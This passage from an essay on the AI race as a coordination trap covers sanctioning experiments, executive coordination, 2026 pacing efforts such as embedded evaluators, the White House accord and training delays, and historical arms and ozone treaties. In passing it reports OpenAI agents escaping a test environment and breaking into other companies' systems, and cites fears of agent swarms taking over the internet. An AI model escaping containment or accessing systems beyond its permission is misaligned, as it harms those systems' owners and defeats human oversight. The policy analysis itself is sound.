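The experiment shows that people will use sanctions, but it is weaker evidence that they will build a system of sanctions, because the experimenters supplied one. Players who moved to the group with sanctions also got away from the free-riders in the other group, who could no longer profit from their contributions. A developer that joins a pause gets no such protection, since a disaster caused by a company outside the agreement would harm it too. Henrich (2006), in a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, asked what would happen if switching were costly, if players knew little about the other group's earnings, or if they could not move and had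 to vote on new rules instead. Rival states are closest to the last case, although no vote binds them.

Ostrom's Nobel lecture describes another experiment that is closer to the question of supply. Groups of eight drew on a shared resource for ten rounds, and could then pay a fee to fine one another. They overused the fines, and the cost substantially reduced their net earnings. Other groups could first talk and decide whether to adopt a sanctioning system of their own. Those that adopted one earned 90 per cent of the best possible return, after fines.

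### Remedies that cost little

Guala (2010) accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in laboratories but finds little support for it in anthropological and historical records. The institutions that people have developed for themselves typically turn one-off encounters into open-ended relationships, which lets people sanction others at no loss to themselves.

In such a relationship, the parties can hold each other to restraint without outside inspectors, as the firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. This works best with two parties. If ten developers have paused and one cheats, the other nine can punish it by racing again, but each of them would also hurt the eight others that kept to the pause, and the danger would return for everybody.

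Monitoring can also be a by-product of something people already do. The fishers of Alanya caught intruders just by turning up to fish. Cloud companies record how much computing each customer uses so that they can send bills. If an AI inspectorate could use those records, part of its work would already be done, although it couldn't tell from a bill whether a customer was training a forbidden system or running a permitted one.

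One party could also pay for everyone. If one of the ten developers valued universal restraint at 25 instead of 5, it would pay the inspectorate's full cost of 20 itself, and the other nine would benefit for free. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small" and notes that small groups can use selective incentives to make their members contribute.

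In AI, the obvious candidate is a government, since it has reason to care about harm to citizens that a company may ignore. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A national government can tax, inspect and fine the companies on its own territory, so it has already solved much of the second-order problem there. But it may not want to use those powers, particularly if it fears a rival state.

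No government has authority over both the United States and China. But two parties can share the cost of verification more easily than ten, because each knows that the project fails without its share and can see whether the other has paid. Getting either country to keep its promise years later looks harder than getting them to share the cost.

As in the herder game, weak outside enforcement can do harm. Ostrom describes experiments with people from ten Colombian villages who relied on local forests. In five villages, the players could talk to each other after the first ten rounds. In the other five, the experimenters set a harvesting limit and penalized players caught exceeding it, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. Players under the limit harvested more than those who could talk. A government that announced a limit on AI training but rarely inspected anyone might similarly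 weaken any existing informal restraint.

### Could a few people arrange a pause?

If small groups can supply their own remedies, it matters how many people would have to agree on an AI pause. Grace's *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026) starts from the observation that only five seem to be needed, namely four executives (Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei) and China's leader. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) had already argued that not building the dangerous machine was an obvious option that deserved at least some consideration.

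In the newer post, Grace considers the supposed obstacles one at a time: perhaps none of the executives has Xi Jinping's phone number, he would refuse to talk, he would build dangerous AI however much it threatened his own country, or they have nothing he wants. Grace doubts that any of these is insurmountable for people with so much money and influence, and says they do not seem to be "bringing their A game". Grace points out that one of them belonged to a world-champion team at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiating alliances.

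One objection is that much of the executives' power depends on boards, investors and staff who expect progress. An executive who agreed to stop might be replaced by one who would not. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40 per cent of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI by July 2026. A joint pause would be easier to defend to investors than a unilateral one, because they would have fewer companies still racing to move their money to. But the agreement would then have to cover Meta and the Chinese developers as well as the four companies that Grace mentions, and each new member could hold out for better terms.

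Overconfidence can also prevent a deal, even between two people with complete control of their companies. Suppose they can either split a prize of 100 equally or race for all of it, with a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If they are equally matched, racing is worth 45 to each, so both should take the 50. But if each believes they have a 60 per cent chance of winning if there is no disaster, each values racing at 54 and rejects the deal. Skill and a record of success may make this worse, because they give both sides reason to think they would win.

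The executives may also be in Tan's saviour's trap, each distrusting the others' safety work. If so, they would want very good proof that their rivals had stopped, which wealth and persuasiveness do not provide.

Better evidence about the companies' relative positions would also help with overconfidence, and inspections would help with distrust. Grace's argument is strong against anyone who treats coordination as impossible without having tried it, but it gives much less reason to think an attempt would succeed. When Amodei and senior staff at rival companies did act together in July, they asked a government for help instead of announcing a deal among themselves. That would make sense if they thought they lacked the power to enforce one.

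### One power over everyone

Some writers think that only a single dominant power can end such traps, and the second-order problem helps explain why that view appeals to them. In the theories of the firm and the state that Ostrom discusses, an entrepreneur or ruler organises everybody else and keeps the surplus. The entrepreneur or ruler therefore has a reason to monitor people and punish them, so people believe the threats.

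The problem with this solution, according to the same theories, is that the ruler can take everything the developers gain. Suppose a ruler spends 20 on the inspectorate and then taxes away the 5 that each of the ten developers gains. The ruler makes a profit of 30, and the developers are left with 0, as they were in the trap. They could stop the ruler only by acting together.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the political danger in an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Alexander had written that giving one overseer control of everything means "you risk Stalin", while total freedom from central authority means getting caught in every multipolar trap, and he called this a really hard problem. But Carlsmith reads him as having chosen the Gardener by the end of *Meditations on Moloch* and accepted much of the risk. Carlsmith finds the same willingness in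 Yudkowsky's idea of a "pivotal act", in which someone uses AI to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky's example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. Yudkowsky does not recommend this and uses it only to indicate how much power would be needed. Carlsmith asks what else a group with that much power could do.

Carlsmith's deeper worry is that the remedy resembles the danger. People fear a misaligned AI because it would try to take control of everything. If the only objection is that it has the wrong values, then a human group with the right values could justifiably do the same. Carlsmith thinks this leaves out what people have learned about power. Humans often want it for its own sake and invent justifications afterwards. Checks and balances, individual rights and open societies are partly a response to that experience, and they restrain even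 rulers who mean well.

Despite his objection, Carlsmith accepts some central enforcement. He thinks it should be illegal to build biological weapons in a basement and is content for governments to regulate nuclear weapons. If the same reasoning applies to AI, he would accept central enforcement there too.

In a later talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks *Meditations on Moloch* treats as one. Sometimes competition leads to a result that every competitor dislikes, as in an arms race, and the solution is to coordinate, even if that is hard in practice. In other cases, one side likes the competition. Carlsmith imagines "locusts" that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They would refuse any deal to slow down, so the others would have to constrain them or prevent them from arising.

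In a multipolar trap, no party wants to race regardless of what the others offer, so coordination can end it. That requires an enforcer with power over the forbidden activity, such as very large training runs, and the parties can keep the right to inspect and replace that enforcer. The case for a dominant power is stronger if some developer or state would race whatever the others offered, or if dangerous AI became so cheap to build that enforcement meant watching everyone.

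### "If I don't, someone else will"

People in the AI race also cite the trap to explain why they take part. According to openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the heads of AI companies are scared of what they are building and want something to defuse the race, but generally don't believe this is possible. Axios reports that the employees who signed the July statement acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any single company from slowing down.

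"If I don't, someone else will" accurately describes a company's incentives if its rivals would build the same system about as soon without it and would not slow down in response to its restraint. These conditions are more plausible for a mid-ranked company than for the leader, whose rivals may need months to catch up and may be copying its methods. The claim can also be partly true. If rivals would make up nine tenths of the progress a company gave up, its restraint would still prevent the other tenth.

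An AI company may be right to race or wrong to, even if another company would take its place. A hired killer may be correct that the client would have found somebody else, but the killing is still wrong. The better defence for an AI company is that it makes the outcome safer, for example by taking more precautions than its replacement would, but that claim needs its own evidence.

The trap explains only why a company doesn't stop alone. The company can still promise to stop if named rivals do, admit outside inspectors, or support a law that would also bind its competitors. These steps have downsides, such as the risk that inspectors may leak secrets, but they would set a company back far less than dropping out of the race. A promise that takes effect only when rivals stop gives those rivals no lead. If an executive cites the trap but refuses all of these steps, competitive pressure alone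 does not explain the refusal.

A forum post, *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, applies this test to Musk, Hassabis and Amodei. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The post describes the executives' insistence that coordination could never happen as "an awfully convenient belief". A convenient belief can still be true. A signature would not bind anyone, but if all three signed, each would find it harder to say that the others would never agree. Signing is so easy, though, that it would be weak evidence that they meant it.

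An action is better evidence the more a company gives up to take it. After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into at least two other companies' systems, Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. So a leading company can stop alone for at least a short time. A company that says it cannot sustain a longer pause could publish how long it could pause and what it would need to see from its rivals before extending it.

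## What has happened when companies and governments tried to slow the race?

OpenAI's pause in July followed an accident, and no rival had to agree to it. From September 2026, companies and governments made more deliberate attempts to slow the race, or at least to monitor it. These attempts are a test of the diagnostic reading, which implies that racers will behave differently once someone removes a condition that keeps them racing.

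In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Each leading AI company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei called this pacing and did not propose a halt to training.

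Two events that summer had changed Amodei's mind about speed. AI had begun to contribute heavily to building its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar flaws could take over the internet. He thought even one or two extra years, if researchers used them well, could greatly reduce the danger.

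### Monitoring

Anthropic could take the first step alone and committed to it immediately. On September 18, it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto the publication of their conclusions.

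METR had been studying Anthropic's rate of progress from inside the company since August. It published the results on November 5, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises them. METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

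Most of the progress METR measured came before Amodei's essay, so these figures do not show that pacing failed. They are more useful as a baseline for a later study of the same kind, which could detect a slowdown at Anthropic if one happens.

The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. In AI, the evidence that would convince a rival that a company is going slowly may also help the rival go faster. Ostrom's herders did not have this problem, because counting a neighbour's animals does not teach anyone how to raise more. An evaluator can avoid revealing useful evidence by publishing only its conclusions, but then the rival has to trust the evaluator.

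Halfway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. The AI Futures Project would prefer to slow the race by capping the computing power that companies use for AI research, and enforcing such a cap would require roughly this kind of check.

An evaluator also needs a promise to check. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, early disclosure protects a pace that companies keep jointly. Companies had no such joint pace in the autumn of 2026, so METR could report how fast Anthropic was moving but not whether it was exceeding a limit that its rivals were also keeping.

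In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the evaluators can stay independent. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can fine the banks. He predicts that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's staff, have the same skills and earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares them instead to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse in a fraud scandal.

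The METR study gives Karpf some support. One member of the team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. But it took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, and it has disagreed with the company in public. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR can embarrass Anthropic, but it cannot make the company act on a finding or insist on continued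 access.

Weaker forms of monitoring have since spread to other companies. On September 29, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei told reporters it was only a start.

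The accord had no dates until December 3. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies then agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Even so, in under three months, outside checking had gone from one company's promise to a dated pledge by six companies. Predictions that rivals would never accept such checks were too pessimistic, at least about their willingness to sign up, but the accord does not limit how fast companies can develop AI.

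### Promises to slow down

In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics still held the decision against it in November, when more than a thousand people signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported the statement in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. A trap argument would lead us to expect a competitor to abandon a promise to stop regardless of what its rivals do, because keeping it may mean falling behind. A promise to stop if named rivals also stop would not have had that weakness.

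By the summer, the companies were asking for a collective arrangement. Axios reported that on June 4 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. In their July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", the employees also asked for an international framework. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with the White House.

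Karpf notes that Amodei's September plan also got favourable responses from both Altman and Musk. Hassabis had already said in Davos that a somewhat slower pace might be good, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed the White House accord. None of this required anyone to give up much. When Amodei (2026) reviewed his three steps at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he could point to the evaluators, the accord and a planned hotline with China, but not to any agreed limit on speed.

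Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and called it "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

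The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This doesn't contradict Amodei, who was measuring what Anthropic loses from the delay, while the forecasters were measuring what everyone else gains. Each week of delay postpones those capabilities by only about 8 to 12 hours because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

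Anthropic's less dramatic promise may do more to slow the race. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better ones. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait recurs with every such model and interrupts the process that is accelerating progress, so how much a measure burdens a company is a poor guide to how much it slows the race.

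Like OpenAI's pause in July, the six-week delay shows that a leading company can slow down without waiting for its rivals. That contradicts the strictest version of the trap argument, in which any restraint is ruinous, but it fits the milder versions. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, the leader slows down alone if the hazard is high enough, and any company a few months ahead can delay six weeks without losing first place. Anthropic also had a commercial reason for part of the delay, because the model was one of its most valuable possessions and could be stolen. A company that kept to a delay after a rival had overtaken it would be harder to reconcile with the trap argument.

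### Laws and payoffs

American law may make it riskier for AI companies to agree to slow down. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Antitrust law exists to stop companies from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a pact to develop AI more slowly looks similar.

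Amodei had anticipated the difficulty, writing that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to the Associated Press, he had also asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. This obstacle is unusually easy to identify. If the companies say the law prevents them from discussing a joint limit, the government can clarify the law, and outsiders can then see whether the discussions begin.

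State laws bind the companies, but so far they mainly require them to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will matter for AI governance elsewhere. Starting January 1, 2027, New York will require incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers, a news site. The New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any of them, and concealing a serious incident could easily be worth more.

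Illinois has gone furthest on monitoring, with a law signed in July that the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. This partly answers Karpf's objection, because a company cannot cancel an audit that the law requires. But the audits do not start until 2028, which is a long wait if AI is improving as fast as METR estimates.

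Amodei now wants a federal law that goes beyond disclosure. Besides the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, he wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, including ones that a company uses only internally. The Trump administration has been reluctant to go that far. In May, Trump cancelled the signing of an order on reviewing new models, telling reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Fortune (2026) reported that the version he signed in June was a voluntary collaboration. Trump's explanation illustrates the second-order problem, since the government that could end the race between American companies is itself competing with China.

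### Washington and Beijing

This competition also limits what any American law can achieve. If Lifland is right that safety needs many years of slowdown, the United States' lead over China is much too short to allow for it. Amodei, who writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", mentions international coordination only briefly. Anyone who relies on domestic rules alone must therefore believe either that alignment is fairly easy or that China will slow down without an agreement.

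The United States and China have at least begun to talk. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, the hotline that Amodei welcomed. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks mentioned that agreement.

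An unwritten understanding can still change what each side expects of the other, and expectations matter a great deal in a trust game. But neither government can cite a written term that the other has broken. The hotline could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, and officials who use it may learn to trust each other, but neither country would learn from it how fast the other was developing AI.

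### Whose interests do the proposals serve?

Karpf grants that Amodei probably means what he writes, but objects that Amodei is proposing to regulate a race he is winning, with rules that resemble what Anthropic already does, and that Anthropic can revise the proposals whenever they get in its way. Karpf also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf trusts Altman much less, but Basu reports that Altman did postpone OpenAI's share sale until the company could, in his words, "make confident safety decisions." Karpf thinks the pace of AI development should be decided by a government that is willing to enforce rules and hold companies liable for harm.

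In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes Amodei's hope for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic succeeds through responsible practices and so pushes its rivals to copy them. Amodei admits that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, and that this lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better practices. He considers this a bad tradeoff because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are woefully inadequate.

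A measure can be useful even when companies support it out of self-interest. Ostrom's herders sign their contract because each expects to profit from it, and a rule that companies want is easier to keep in force than one they resent. The danger is that the agreement will harm people outside it, and a partial test for this is whether a company also supports rules that would hurt it. Amodei opposes a federal law that would stop states from being stricter, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause carelessly even when they comply with regulations. Neither position obviously benefits Anthropic. But both are only stated positions, and Karpf's question about who decides would remain even if Amodei's motives were perfect.

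### How much of the diagnosis has 2026 tested?

| Measure | Who can end it | Does it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Anthropic | No |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Each company | No |
| Six-week training delay | Anthropic | By a few days |
| 14-day waiting period | Anthropic | By a few weeks, if it lasts |
| State laws on incidents and audits | Legislatures | No |
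| US-China incident channel | Either government | No |

All the measures in the table that slow development are voluntary, and the only ones that a company cannot cancel are about information. In most of the models, the remedy is a limit shared by several parties, with monitoring and a penalty for breaking it. Nobody has tried this yet. The conditions that the diagnosis identifies as causes of the race are still largely in place, so the companies' continued racing doesn't count against it. For the same reason, the record gives the diagnosis little support. Anthropic changed its conduct somewhat, but before anyone had changed its incentives much.

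The year's events disproved one version of the predictive reading, the forecast that nothing would happen. Executives named ways to slow the race, six companies accepted outside checks, and one delayed a model. The forecast that not enough would happen in time could still be right, and fewer than three months of evidence could hardly have refuted it.

Better evidence may come soon, such as whether a company holds back a model that an auditor objects to in 2027, or whether Anthropic's waiting period survives if a rival overtakes it. The most informative event would be several leading companies adopting a verified limit with real penalties, because if that failed, defenders of the diagnosis could not blame the failure on a weak remedy.

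### Older cases of restraint

Since the record of attempts to slow AI is so short, advocates of restraint look to other technologies. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, cites three cases in his April 2025 TED talk, *The Narrow Path*, in which people stopped a race that might have seemed unstoppable: nuclear testing, the damage to the ozone layer and the editing of human embryos (Harris, 2025). He concedes that AI is much harder, but adds that "we haven't even really tried".

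The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty. The pause failed in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the following month it exploded the largest bomb in history. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on inspections. Other countries can detect an atmospheric test from far away, so that part of the ban needed no inspectors.

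Easy monitoring and public fear of radioactive fallout helped bring about the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which covered only the tests that monitors could detect. Testing continued underground, and most of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests took place after 1963. AI development is also only partly visible to outsiders. Everyone notices when a company releases a model, but few people know how the company uses its models internally. A pause that covered only releases could let companies keep racing in private, where models help to build their successors.

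Governments changed the payoffs when they acted to protect the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, and later set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. Chemical companies could sell substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States far more than it cost even if other countries did nothing, so the biggest players hardly faced a prisoner's dilemma. Monitoring also helped. In 2018, scientists reported that one banned CFC was declining too slowly. Others later traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

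AI developers have no substitute that offers most of the expected benefits of superintelligence at a slightly higher cost. The trade restrictions are easier to imitate. Few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so a group of countries that controlled them could refuse to supply anyone outside an agreement. That would require the countries to be willing, and those that believed the winner of the race would take everything might prefer to keep the chips for themselves.

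Harris's claim that the United States and China coordinated to prevent the editing of embryos is too strong. Scientific academies from both countries helped organise a 2015 summit, where the organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to proceed with births from edited embryos until the safety questions were settled. But the governments signed no treaty. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Congress has kept American regulators from considering trials of embryo editing. National law and the disapproval of other scientists restrained the practice, and there was little pressure to pursue it. Parents can usually avoid passing on a serious genetic disease by other means, and no country expects to fall behind because a rival edits a few embryos.

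A list of successes cannot show how often restraint succeeds. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, the Soviet Union rejected the terms, and both built large arsenals. Governments banned biological weapons in 1972 in a convention with no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. Adding these failures to Harris's cases makes the record less encouraging, but it also shows that restraint held best where cheating was easy to detect or hardly worth the effort.

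Limits on weapons that are easy to see have not always lasted. The naval treaty of 1922 limited battleships, which are about as hard to hide as any weapon, and it held for more than a decade. But Japan decided it would rather build more warships, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would withdraw.

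## Can a forecast of failure help to cause it?

Harris cites the test ban and the ozone treaty to argue against the word "inevitable". He says companies are releasing AI in a way that nobody seems comfortable with because many people believe this is inevitable. He calls that belief "a self-fulfilling prophecy that breeds fatalism", because people who hold it stop looking for alternatives. People who see the same obstacles but think that changing course is "difficult" keep looking for a way past them.

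If he is right, a trap argument can do harm even when its author means it as a diagnosis, because readers who take it for a prediction may act on that prediction and help make it true.

People can cause an outcome that none of them wants. In Alexander's example, no fish farmer wants a polluted lake, but they pollute it anyway. So it is not enough for Harris to argue that the laws of physics would not push AI into society if "literally no one on Earth wanted this to happen". His case depends on whether people would act differently if they expected something better of each other.

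### When expectations decide the outcome

The sociologist Robert Merton made the idea famous in a 1948 essay, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. His main example is a sound bank in 1932. Depositors hear a rumour that the bank cannot pay them, and they rush to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so this one fails. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. He noted that the prophet then cites the events as proof of having been right from the start.

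A trust game between two AI developers can go the same way. Suppose each gets 10 if both pace and 2 if both race. A developer that races alone gets 8, and one that paces alone gets 0. If a developer thinks its rival will pace with probability p, pacing is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 8p + 2(1 − p). Pacing is the better choice when

10p > 8p + 2(1 − p), which gives p > 1/2.

(In Katzke and Futerman's version of the trust game, the threshold was only one in nine, because racing alone paid much less.)

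Two developers who each give the other a 60 per cent chance of pacing will both pace. If a respected forecaster convinces them that the chance is 40 per cent, both will race, and the forecaster will seem to have been right. A developer that doesn't believe the forecast will still race if it thinks its rival does, so a public forecast can do more damage than a private one.

A forecast has this effect only if it moves expectations across the threshold. Lowering them from 90 per cent to 60, or from 30 to 10, changes nothing. Harris's choice of words may therefore matter less than he thinks. A developer who hears that restraint is "difficult", and takes this to mean one chance in five, will race just like one who hears that racing is inevitable.

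If everyone believed the forecaster, a prediction of either restraint or racing would come true, so the forecaster could not choose between them on accuracy alone. Real forecasters rarely have that much influence, and a developer can lose by acting on false hope. If it holds back because it believes the chance of restraint is 60 per cent, when the true chance is 30, its average payoff is 3, compared with 3.8 from racing.

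In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a player's expectations about the rival don't affect the best choice, because racing gives that player a better result whatever the rival does. Harris says that once "everyone knows that everyone knows" the current path is insane, the rational choice is to coordinate. That is true in a trust game, but the fish farmers would go on polluting however well they all understood the damage.

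A gloomy forecast can do harm even in a prisoner's dilemma, by discouraging the people who might change the game. For example, someone who persuades each of ten developers that the others will never pay for an inspectorate can keep it from being funded. Similar forecasts can discourage engineers from building verification devices and legislators from spending years on a bill.

Merton credited institutions such as deposit insurance with ending bank runs, and did not conclude that people should stop talking about banks. Insured depositors have little reason to run even if they hear a rumour. Merton thought self-fulfilling prophecies work only where such controls are absent. A verified limit with penalties would do something similar for AI developers, because each could pace its work without much faith in the others. Until such a limit exists, their expectations of each other matter a great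 deal, at least if their race resembles the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model or the Trust world of Roussel and colleagues.

### Fear and distrust pull in opposite directions

A forecast of disaster can also change how attractive racing looks. Suppose that, without a disaster, a developer that races alone gets 16, and each gets 4 if both race. If either races, there is a risk of a disaster that leaves both with 0. If that risk is 50 per cent, the expected values are the 8 and 2 in the example above. The table shows how confident a developer must be that its rival will pace before pacing becomes the better choice.

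| Race risk the developer perceives | Racing alone | Both racing | Chance of the rival pacing must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12 | 3 | No chance is high enough |
| 40% | 9.6 | 2.4 | 86% |
| 50% | 8 | 2 | 50% |
| 70% | 4.8 | 1.2 | 19% |
| 90% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 5% |

Many warnings about AI make a race seem more dangerous and coordination seem less likely. Raising the perceived risk of a race favours restraint, and somewhere between 25 and 40 per cent it turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game. Lowering the perceived odds of coordination favours racing, because a developer that expects no agreement expects its rival to race.

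Suppose two developers put the race risk at 50 per cent and each thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to pace, so both pace. A report then persuades them that the race risk is 70 per cent. If that is all they learn, they have even more reason to pace, because each now needs only 19 per cent confidence that the other will. But if the report also persuades them that rivals almost never hold back, and their confidence falls to 15 per cent, both will race even though they are more frightened than before.

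If a developer is certain that its rival will race, fear of disaster no longer affects its choice. Pacing then has a payoff of 0, while racing has a positive expected payoff as long as disaster isn't certain. This is close to Tan's result, where the severity of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision once a rival is about to deploy. The example makes pacing less attractive by treating losing the race as no better than a disaster. A developer that minded losing less would need less confidence that its rival would pace before doing so itself.

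The philosopher Hans Jonas relied on fear to help people avoid disaster. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he argued that when humanity's survival is at stake, people should give more weight to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss. Prophets of doom speak to prevent what they describe. Jonas thought it would be very unjust to mock them later because things had not turned out so badly, since having been wrong may be their merit. Merton called forecasts that defeat themselves "suicidal prophecies".

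Jonas's defence makes alarmists hard to hold to account, because they can claim credit whenever a disaster doesn't happen. For the ozone layer, we can check this claim by tracing the steps from the scientists' warnings to the restrictions and the fall in CFCs. Anyone who says that a warning about AI averted a disaster should be able to point to a similar chain of events. Jonas's prophet also needs an audience that thinks it can still do something, so adding "and nobody will stop" to a prophecy of doom works against its purpose.

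### Who spreads the expectation of a race?

Some people who do not fear a catastrophe also predict that rivals will race. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American politicians use the race with China as a central argument against regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, wanted to beat China by innovating faster, without burdening developers with European-style rules.

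In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the policy of racing, which its supporters justify by saying that a country's rival will race, could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. They argue that no rival is bound to race, and that a country that starts racing makes its rival more likely to do so. The rival then has a reason to fear domination, and may wrongly conclude that mutual restraint was never possible.

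In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between companies and countries, and many developers let anyone download their leading models. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public statements nor its known investments supported the view that it was racing to AGI. This evidence is now dated, at least for the American companies, which Amodei described in November 2026 as rarely more than a few months apart. If a race has begun, a warning against starting one comes too late, but the rivals' expectations of each other may still keep it going.

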